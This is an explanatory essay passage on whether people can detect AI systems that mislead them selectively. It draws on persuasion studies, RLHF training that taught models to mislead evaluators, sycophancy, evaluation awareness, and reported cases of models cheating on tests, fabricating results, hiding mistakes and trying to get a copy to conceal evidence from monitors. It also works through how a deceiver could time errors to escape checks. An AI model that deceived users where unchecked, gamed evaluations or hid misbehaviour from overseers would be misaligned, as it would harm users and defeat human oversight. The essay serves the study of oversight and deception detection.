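In the main calculations, a user relaxes if the first three of ten rounds are safe, and then checks each remaining round with probability one in four. She makes 3 + 7 × 0.25 = 4.75 checks on average instead of ten. As long as the developer is safe, she does better than a user who checks every round, and a user who never checks does better still, even though that user is the least prepared for an unsafe developer.

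What happens next depends on the cost of checking. Bashir and colleagues ran simulations in which the penalty for unsafe systems was only a fifth of the extra cost of safety. When the cost of checking was low, enough users kept checking that developers kept their systems safe. At a middling cost, the populations went through cycles in which users stopped checking, developers began making unsafe systems, and users started checking again. When the cost was high, most users at first adopted the systems without checking, developers took advantage of this, and eventually people stopped using the systems. A penalty larger than the extra cost of safety changed the outcome, because developers then had reason to make safe systems even if nobody checked.

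The model contains no data about real users, so it shows when they would benefit from checking less, but not how much less they actually check. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that many people may not be very vigilant to begin with. The model also leaves out Sobel's enemy, because each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. A user who checks the first few rounds therefore finds out which kind she has.

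A more patient developer could be safe for three rounds, until the user relaxes, and unsafe from then on. A user who checked every round would suffer one unsafe round before she stopped. The relaxed user, who has a one-in-four chance of checking each round, would suffer about three and a half on average. If the developer could also predict which rounds she would check, it could be unsafe in all the others without her ever finding out, for an average of 5.25 unsafe rounds.

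The translator is in a similar position. She can check 300 of her 1,000 answers, and a selective assistant gets 2% of those wrong and 22% of the rest, or 160 in all. Suppose that after a good year she checks only the filing deadlines and the largest sums, 100 answers in every 1,000, and that the assistant can tell which answers she checks. It can now safely mislead her on 900 answers instead of 700. It makes about 2 errors where she looks and 198 where she doesn't, so the total rises to 200 while the error rate she sees stays at 2%. She will also take longer to expose an assistant that sometimes slips. If it mistakes 1 in 20 checked answers for unchecked ones, she needs about 1,350 checks to expose it, which now takes 13,500 answers instead of 4,500.

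How she chooses the 100 answers matters more than how many she checks. If she drew them at random from the 300, the assistant could not tell which of the 300 it could safely get wrong. If it treated them all as unchecked, she would find about 22 errors in her 100 checks and would notice the problem very quickly. Random selection therefore saves her two-thirds of the work and still protects every answer she can check. The other 700 answers remain as exposed as before.

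## How well people detect misleading explanations and arguments

The translator cannot check 700 of her 1,000 answers, but she can ask the assistant to justify any of them. If it tells her that her spare room qualifies as an office, she can ask why and look for mistakes in the reply. She may recognize bad reasoning even though she doesn't know tax law. Asking for justifications therefore looks like a good way to disprove the argument's fourth premise, that nothing she does within the conversation will expose a deceptive system.

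### Where the flaw can be

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. An argument for a false conclusion therefore has either a false premise or an invalid step, which a careful reader may find. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss quiz questions with an adviser, and noticed that some wrong answers were hard for the adviser to defend coherently.

But she may not be able to see the flaw. Suppose the rules allow the deduction only if she uses the room for nothing but work, and her guests sleep in it. If the assistant says she can claim for a home office because many translators do, she will probably notice that this doesn't follow. If it says that any room regularly used for work qualifies, and that she works in hers every day, the reasoning is valid and she knows the second premise is true. The first premise is false, but she may not notice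 because it is the rule she was asking about.

The assistant can also mislead her without saying anything false, so she could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. Most everyday arguments give reasons that make a conclusion likely but don't guarantee it, and one more fact can make it unlikely again. For example, the assistant might correctly say that spreading the cost of her new computer over several years will lower her tax bill in each of them, but leave out that deducting it all now would save her more.

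A selective system would presumably rely on false premises and omissions rather than invalid steps, which she could spot without knowing any tax law.

### Reasons given and real reasons

An AI system may give a good argument for its advice that is not the reason it gave that advice. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that research on "explainable AI" traditionally tried to make a system's internal processes understandable. A language model can instead write what they call a pseudo-explanation, which reads like a justification but may reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

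The holiday assistant that favours hotels for a fee might explain a recommendation by saying that the hotel is close to the beach and has good reviews. Both statements may be true, and even good reasons to stay there, but the explanation is still unfaithful because the assistant chose the hotel for the fee. An honest assistant can also give an unfaithful explanation, for instance if it gets a sum right and then describes a method it didn't use.

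If a deceptive system explained its reasoning faithfully, the explanation would reveal the deception. But the user sees only the text, so she can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. At best, this helps her decide whether the advice is right, but she still can't tell what the system was doing when it gave the advice.

### Reading explanations for signs of deception

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, describes 1,192 Americans who each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it. GPT-3,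 an early language model, had written the reasons by completing the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because".

The main results concern the headlines. The peer-reviewed 2025 version covers only those, with 11,780 ratings from 589 participants. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. An explanation might have exposed the mistake, but adding one raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

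Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suspect that the deceptive explanations were more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that people who already lean towards the right answer can shift their ratings further when a deceptive AI disagrees with them than when an honest one agrees. The researchers also hadn't included this comparison in their preregistered plan.

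These results are dated, since GPT-3 was far weaker than current models. The researchers also used only its better outputs. For each of 40 headlines, they generated five honest and five deceptive explanations, ranked them by relevance and lack of repetition, checked them by hand, and ended up with one of each for 28 headlines. Checking isn't easy even for researchers. One example in the 2024 paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

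Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied what makes a misleading explanation work. They imagined an attacker who can't change an AI's wrong answer but can change how the AI explains it. In an experiment with more than 200 people, they varied the kind of reasoning (such as an analogy or a step-by-step procedure), the evidence (such as citations and statistics, or equations), the tone and the visual presentation. Participants reported almost the same trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones.

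Trust in wrong answers stayed highest when the explanation resembled an expert's, with authoritative evidence, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the field. It fell sharply when the style didn't match the subject. People were more vulnerable on harder tasks, and more vulnerable in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. This fits the earlier point about where a flaw can be, since readers can often follow the steps of a proof but can't tell whether a statistic is real just by looking at it.

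By contrast, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success in the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed. Perhaps flattery works better over five minutes of conversation than in a single written explanation. But a user who had learned to distrust flattery would be no safer from a system that sounded like a sober professional.

Fan and colleagues also found that participants' trust on each task depended mainly on that task's explanation and very little on earlier tasks. Repeatedly catching misleading explanations gradually lowered trust, but a run of good ones restored it.

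### Too many claims to check

The most recent large test of AI persuasion used much stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. In the first, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition argued for positions on British policy. They had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to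 the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Persuading people did not necessarily mean deceiving them, since the policy questions had no correct answer and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade by providing information. But the AI and human persuaders both made false claims, so the researchers could test whether people noticed. People barely noticed. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People were as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

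The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters given extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

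People reading 300 words at a time probably don't stop to examine each claim, so a larger number of claims may not help them catch a falsehood. Asking for more evidence may not help either. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports another experiment, in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when researchers told it to rely on facts instead of tactics such as storytelling.

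The AI's effect on attitudes mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about political opinions, but less so about decisions that people make once, such as the translator's tax return, which she will have filed before her confidence in her home office fades.

### Whether truth has an advantage

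The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than is widely assumed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, set out the case for optimism in more detail. People recognise strong arguments and are moved by them more than by weak ones, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. There are usually more and better arguments for true claims than for false ones. So if AI makes it easier for everyone to produce arguments, true claims should benefit most.

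Costello and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale in three of the four experiments, and the share of the model's substantive claims that were clearly false.

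| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could lie, its arguments against conspiracies were not reliably more persuasive on average than its arguments for them. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. Telling the model to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds but did not significantly reduce its ability to debunk them. This protection came from the instruction to the model,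 since participants were no better at detecting lies than before.

Truth had an advantage in some respects. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Debunking also had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while promoting the theory had little effect.

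False beliefs were also easy to correct. The researchers later told the misled participants what had happened and had an AI rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This may show that people respond to good evidence, but the same result would be expected if they tended to believe whichever AI had spoken to them last. Learning that the first AI had lied presumably contributed to the drop as well.

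Other experiments have found a clearer advantage for truth. PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* describes four experiments in which people or GPT-3.5 wrote messages based on information that was supposed to be true or false. Readers found the truthful messages more persuasive, while the false ones often made them believe the claim less. Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only when participants were already confident in their own answers.

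These results are easier to reconcile if people are good at judging arguments by what they already know. Costello's participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so they probably knew few facts they could use to resist the model's arguments. The model gave them invented facts, and they drew roughly the conclusion those facts would have supported if true. People can be as discerning as Mercier believes and still be misled this way. His case gives the translator good reason to be confident when she knows something about the subject, but much less reason when she doesn't.

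### Knowledge and habits of thought

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) gave 15 people a chatbot and five tasks for securing a Windows computer. Participants had no web access. For the last two tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice. Eight participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none. As the paper's title suggests, people may rely on advice they don't trust.

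Participants were most suspicious of advice to leave the computer unencrypted or disable its automatic screen lock, because it clashed with what they knew or felt to be right. They generally trusted advice to run several antivirus programs at once, reasoning that one might catch what another missed. That argument is reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the programs can interfere with each other, and the chatbot didn't mention this.

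In a study by Danry and colleagues, people who saw deceptive explanations believed a false headline more if they considered themselves better informed about it. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's explanation, so a convincing false explanation may itself have made them feel well informed.

It isn't clear whether careful thinkers do better. Danry and colleagues gave participants three questions designed to catch people who go with their first answer, and doing well on these didn't protect anyone from deceptive explanations. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high "need for cognition", roughly a taste for thinking hard, were best able to resist persuasion. The two studies used different measures, and three questions are a rough test. People who enjoy thinking may also be more willing to keep arguing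 with an adviser, which Danry's participants couldn't do.

Scepticism about AI gives only partial protection. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI less were less affected by a wrong verdict on its own, but the additional effect of a deceptive explanation did not depend on trust. Fan and colleagues found that younger people, people with less formal education and people who trusted AI highly were the most susceptible, while older and highly educated participants relied more on their own knowledge.

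### Whether training in logic would help

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to reason logically, and their results offer some support. They classified an explanation as logically valid if the AI's verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was. Participants were less inclined to believe a false headline when the deceptive explanation defending it was logically invalid. For true headlines that the AI called false, the effect was not statistically significant.

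Better training might help people notice invalid steps more quickly, but they still wouldn't know which premises were false. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI that blames the climate crisis on vaccine production because the process uses lyophilisation and chromatography. Vaccine makers do use both techniques, but there is no evidence that either produces significant emissions. A reader who is good at logic could see that the argument assumes these emissions are large, but she would need the figures to know that the assumption is false.

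This helps if the figures are easy to find. The translator could work out that everything the assistant said about her spare room depends on one rule, and look up that rule instead of paying an accountant to review the whole return. It helps less if the rule takes expertise to interpret. There is also a risk that someone who has learned to look for invalid steps will be reassured when she finds none, even though a capable deceptive system would have little reason to include any.

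Omissions are even harder to detect. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which false information was no more persuasive than true but selective information. Costello and colleagues found something similar (last row of the table). When they told GPT-4o to be accurate, only about 6% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were clearly false, yet it still raised belief in those theories.

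Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lying with Truths* that carefully selected fragments, all of them true, could lead readers to infer a nonexistent connection between events. The readers were AI agents standing in for human users, so the results may not apply to people. Models with stronger reasoning abilities were more susceptible, apparently because they were better at linking the fragments into a story. If people are similar, those who are better at drawing conclusions could be more vulnerable to this kind of deception.

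### Answers that somebody could look up

In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, the standard model made about 13 concrete, checkable claims per conversation. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, about three of these were false. A participant who looked up three claims at random would have had roughly a 54% chance of finding a false one (1 − 0.772³). So even if people could hardly ever recognise a lie by reading it, a few minutes with a search engine would often have revealed that this model was making false claims.

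In the other experiments on false statements, too, participants could in principle have found the answers, although Jones and colleagues told theirs not to look anything up and Lit and colleagues blocked web access. These studies measure how often people use the text and their own knowledge to detect a falsehood that someone else already knows is false. None of them tested how often people would detect falsehoods from a system that knew more about the whole subject than anyone.

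It would be very hard to measure directly how well people detect deception by an AI more capable than they are, because researchers have to identify falsehoods before they can count the ones participants miss. Danry and colleagues identified them by following a professional fact-checker's procedures, and Costello and colleagues used an AI with access to the web. If no available checker could identify a system's false claims, researchers would record them as true, and participants who believed them would appear to have judged correctly.

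One also cannot simply extrapolate from the existing results. Users with a browser and their own money at stake should do better than participants who were not allowed to look anything up and had little to lose. But users should do worse against a system that picks false premises they don't know enough to recognize, since the models in these experiments did not tailor their falsehoods to what each reader could check.

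## Whether AI systems mislead where they expect not to be checked

The argument's third premise is that a deceptive system can tell well enough which answers will go unchecked, and misleads only in those answers. Training could produce this pattern without anyone intending it, because people reward answers they approve of and can't penalise errors they miss. The pattern could also arise if a system pursued a goal of its own and hid it from people who would object.

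### Errors that survive training

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings, whether or not the answers are true.

Suppose the people rating tax answers know no more tax law than the translator. They approve 95% of correct sums and 5% of wrong ones, so training makes the sums more accurate. When someone asks about a spare room where guests sleep, the raters approve 75% of the answers that wrongly allow the deduction. They approve only 60% of the answers that correctly rule it out, because these seem unhelpful. The same training therefore makes the model worse on deductions. If the raters had approved both answers equally often, training would have neither corrected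 the error nor made it more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as the first systematic study of this effect. Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and two possible answers. A model chose an answer and argued for it, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether the answer was right. In a second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program a model wrote, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. They used 250 questions per task to compare each model before and after training.

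| Task and source of reward | Change in how often evaluators approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

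After training, the models' answers were correct hardly more often, but evaluators approved them more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, which the paper's summary writes as percentages. In relative terms, both increases are about 60%. The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the difference. In the first reading experiment, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

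Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all of the evaluator's tests, usually three to five, although the model had never seen them. This is very close to selective error, since these programs worked on the inputs that people tried and failed on others.

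Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem. Evaluators spent as much time on the models trained on the original reward as on the untrained ones, or slightly more, so lack of effort doesn't explain why they were misled.

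The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, and three minutes is too short for most people to read the whole passage. In the programming task, the researchers had no large set of human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed simple tests because they had noticed that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. This built part of the weakness of human checking into the reward. The reading results are stronger evidence because the rewards came from people's judgements, and in the first experiment those people had worked without a time limit.

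Later evidence on a different kind of dishonesty is less clear. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined "faking", where a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. Among six models from two families, those trained on preferences did not fake significantly more often than those trained only on example answers. Six models are too few to rule out a modest effect, and faking an answer to a harmful request differs from defending a wrong answer to an ordinary one.

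In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training fitted the model's errors to what a typical evaluator would miss, though the model had no information about the particular person judging it. An accountant using an assistant trained this way would catch many of the errors that the raters missed, but the translator would miss roughly the same ones as the raters. The third premise could therefore hold for her even though the assistant never makes a prediction about her.

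### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, tailors a model's errors to each user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to human raters, who were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Training on these preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable.

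Suppose the translator writes, "I can deduct my spare room, can't I?" A sycophantic assistant agrees whether or not she is right. If she is wrong, she has little reason to check the answer, because it confirms what she already believed. The assistant's errors therefore fall where she is least likely to look. It only has to recognise her opinion, which she has put in the question.

She can test for this without knowing any tax law. If she asks the question twice in separate conversations, hinting at a different answer each time, a sycophantic assistant may contradict itself. The test would not expose an assistant that always gave the same wrong answer because raters had liked it, or because the answer served a goal.

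### Telling a test from ordinary use

Unlike a sycophantic system, one that hides a goal must have an aim that its users don't share, and it must behave well when someone who would object is likely to notice. Lacsina's *AI that lies?* describes research that OpenAI published in 2025 with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The research found models that could deliberately mislead users to pursue hidden objectives. OpenAI stressed that it had seen no widespread harmful behaviour of this kind in products such as ChatGPT.

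One ability such a system would need is recognising that an interaction is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) that it might be being tested.

Recent models show high rates of evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes a simulation in which models used simulated tools to redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's past work. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original records of the work, which came from several models. In separate tests by Apollo Research, Astra voiced such awareness in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting.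 At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

These counts could understate or overstate how often awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. A model might recognise a test without writing so, or mention that it may be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. OpenAI therefore also looked for cases where reasoning about being graded or monitored seemed to lead to the good behaviour. Such cases were more common with Astra than with Sol in some tests and less common in others. When OpenAI left out all the simulated tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, so voiced awareness doesn't explain why Astra behaved better. Apollo Research, which had only three days for its own tests, was more cautious. It considered that with so much evaluation awareness,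 low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

None of these measurements covers the harder task of predicting what a particular user will check in each answer. They do make it more plausible that a capable system could learn to do this, since both tasks involve inferring from small details who is watching.

### Cheating and false reports in 2026

METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It could not get a reliable figure because the model exploited flaws in the test or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if this cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A user who saw only the final scores would have greatly overestimated the model's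 competence.

METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour and, in some incidents OpenAI shared with METR, tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they involved models that hid mistakes and made up data. The Swedish article *Avslöjandet* (Colliander, 2026) adds that OpenAI had observed all of them during training or evaluation in the previous six months.

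Later that month the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done (republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy when a task gets difficult. A developer that rewards persistence may therefore also reward false claims of success if it cannot tell them from true ones.

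The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable in another test, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. In the simulation of internal coding work, OpenAI's monitor still flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks, compared with 19.5% of Sol's, for minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence and claiming more success than the model had achieved.

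The evidence for this problem varies by model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties", though this is a developer's assessment of its own model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the security company Gray Swan found Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited gaps in the scoring 62.8% of the time across 25 test scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%.

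Many of these false reports would be easy to expose. If a model says it has run a program's tests when it hasn't, anyone can run them and find out. A system that chose its errors well would lie about something harder to check. But people delegate work to save time, so they may not check even the claims they could easily check. The translator would probably accept "I have compared every figure with your invoices" because comparing them was the job she wanted to avoid.

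### Strategy or confusion

Sceptics can accept all these findings and still doubt they show strategic deception. Researchers often choose tasks because they provoke bad behaviour, so the rates they report don't carry over to ordinary use. Some earlier studies instructed models to deceive or trained them on malicious examples, and Wen and colleagues note the sceptics' objection that such behaviour would not arise naturally.

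A model that gives a false report may also be confused about what it has done. OpenAI attributes most of the misbehaviour in coding work to over-eagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It has a separate category for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither Astra nor Sol was flagged for these in the simulation. Evaluation awareness can also reflect confusion. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tested Astra, notes that in past incidents models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated. A model that acts carelessly because it wrongly believes its environment is simulated is dangerous but not deceptive.

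The objection about artificial prompts barely applies to Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, which used ordinary ratings and never asked the model to mislead anyone. Their work also suggests that deliberately created cases are a poor guide to natural ones. One method of inspecting a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on theirs. Artificial cases are therefore weaker evidence in both directions, including for the claim that people could detect natural deception because they have detected the artificial kind.

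Confusion explains some findings better than others. A model that had lost track of its work should sometimes report failure after succeeding. In nearly all the published cases, the model instead claimed success after failing, although researchers were mainly looking for such cases. In one of Apollo Research's tests, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. The falsification therefore depended on what the instructions said was at stake, which random slips would not. Clearer instructions could also have helped a model that had misunderstood the task. But misunderstanding the original task explains less naturally why Astra sometimes repeated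 false claims to a person or withheld corrections when asked follow-up questions.

Even if the AI has no strategy, training that rewards errors people miss is enough to make the translator's checks a poor guide to the answers she can't check. There is also better evidence that selective errors arise this way than that they arise from strategy.

### The cases nobody caught

Every known case of a model misleading people is one that somebody caught. These cases are good evidence that present systems sometimes mislead people where they can be caught, which counts against the strong version of the argument, since it requires that they never do. But we can infer little from these cases about how often models mislead people without being caught.

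A model may receive fewer flags for misbehaviour because it misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more. In OpenAI's simulation, Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra 34. Suppose every flag was correct and the monitor caught half of Sol's misbehaviour, so that Sol misbehaved 146 times. If the monitor also caught half of Astra's, Astra misbehaved 68 times and was clearly the better model. But if it caught only a quarter of Astra's, Astra misbehaved 136 times and had hardly improved on Sol. These catch rates are invented, but the monitor may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relied on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

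Researchers can sometimes estimate how many false reports they have missed by using two independent checks. If one check finds 40 false reports, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the second check found half of what the first did. It therefore probably found about half of all the false reports, which puts the total at around 60. This method works if every false report is about equally easy to find. It fails if the system avoids misleading people where they can check, because both checks will then miss its worst errors.

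METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since monitoring that catches cheating and concealment would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. It credited OpenAI with not training the model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning, because such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. METR also warned that it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the findings before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

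OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 models come close to the case METR described. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests. But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post that quotes the models' system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

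A model might cheat less in tests because it is more honest or because it is better at recognising tests. The omissions suggest a third possibility, which doesn't require the model to be strategic. If training penalises false statements, which people can find, but rarely penalises omissions, which nobody notices, a model will learn to make fewer false statements and leave more out. The translator would then get a report that was true in every sentence but didn't mention the invoices her assistant couldn't read.

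## The same problem in AI training: weak supervisors and stronger systems

To train a model to stop leaving problems out of its reports, a developer needs a supervisor that can notice what is missing. The supervisor is a person or another model that judges outputs and so decides what to reward. Far fewer people can judge a 40-page tax opinion than can judge a short sum.

Scalable oversight is research on how people or weaker models can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that a human will have fully understood why each answer people rely on is correct, using the model as a tool without deferring much to it. The translator would likewise want to understand why the AI's answers about her tax return are correct.

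A supervisor deciding which of an AI's outputs to reward faces the same kind of problem as a user deciding which to rely on. When the system knows more than they do, the supervisor may approve bad outputs for the same reasons that the user may trust them. Experiments on supervisors are therefore also evidence about users. Many of these experiments follow an idea that Cotra proposed in 2021, now known as sandwiching. The AI's ability falls between that of a non-expert, who has to judge its work, and that of an expert, who knows the right answers and can assess how well the non-expert did.

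### One adviser or two

In a set-up called consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, and a weaker judge questions the AI and decides whether to accept the answer. A user who asks a single assistant to defend its advice is in the judge's position.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

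In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared consultancy and debate on questions outside the judges' expertise. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers, and wrote pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to one statement, the government banned the flights, which held back an existing market. According to the other, it paid for some exploratory research and gave up.

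Participants picked a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of consultancy or debate, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment. The table shows the two simplest versions.

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
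| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Average confidence before | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| Average confidence after | 73.4 | 67.9 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 16 people | 19 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 18 people | 4 people |

The most informative result is how often people changed their answers. In consultancy, 18 of the 41 people who started with the right answer (44%) gave it up, and 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong answer (41%) corrected it, so people were about as likely to move away from the truth as towards it. In debate, only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) gave it up, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer (35%) corrected it.

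The accuracy figures alone are weaker evidence. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so it had more room to improve. It finished at 57.6%, only a little better than a coin toss, while the other group finished at 48.8%, and that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

One debate suggests why an opponent might help. The debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. A judge who has heard of Concorde can use this against the claim that commercial supersonic flight had turned out not to be viable. If the judge had heard only from a consultant defending the false statement, she would have had to think of Concorde herself. People judge arguments largely by what they already know, and an opponent can remind them of the relevant part. Carro and colleagues did not test this explanation, and such reminders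 would not help a judge who knows nothing relevant to the question.

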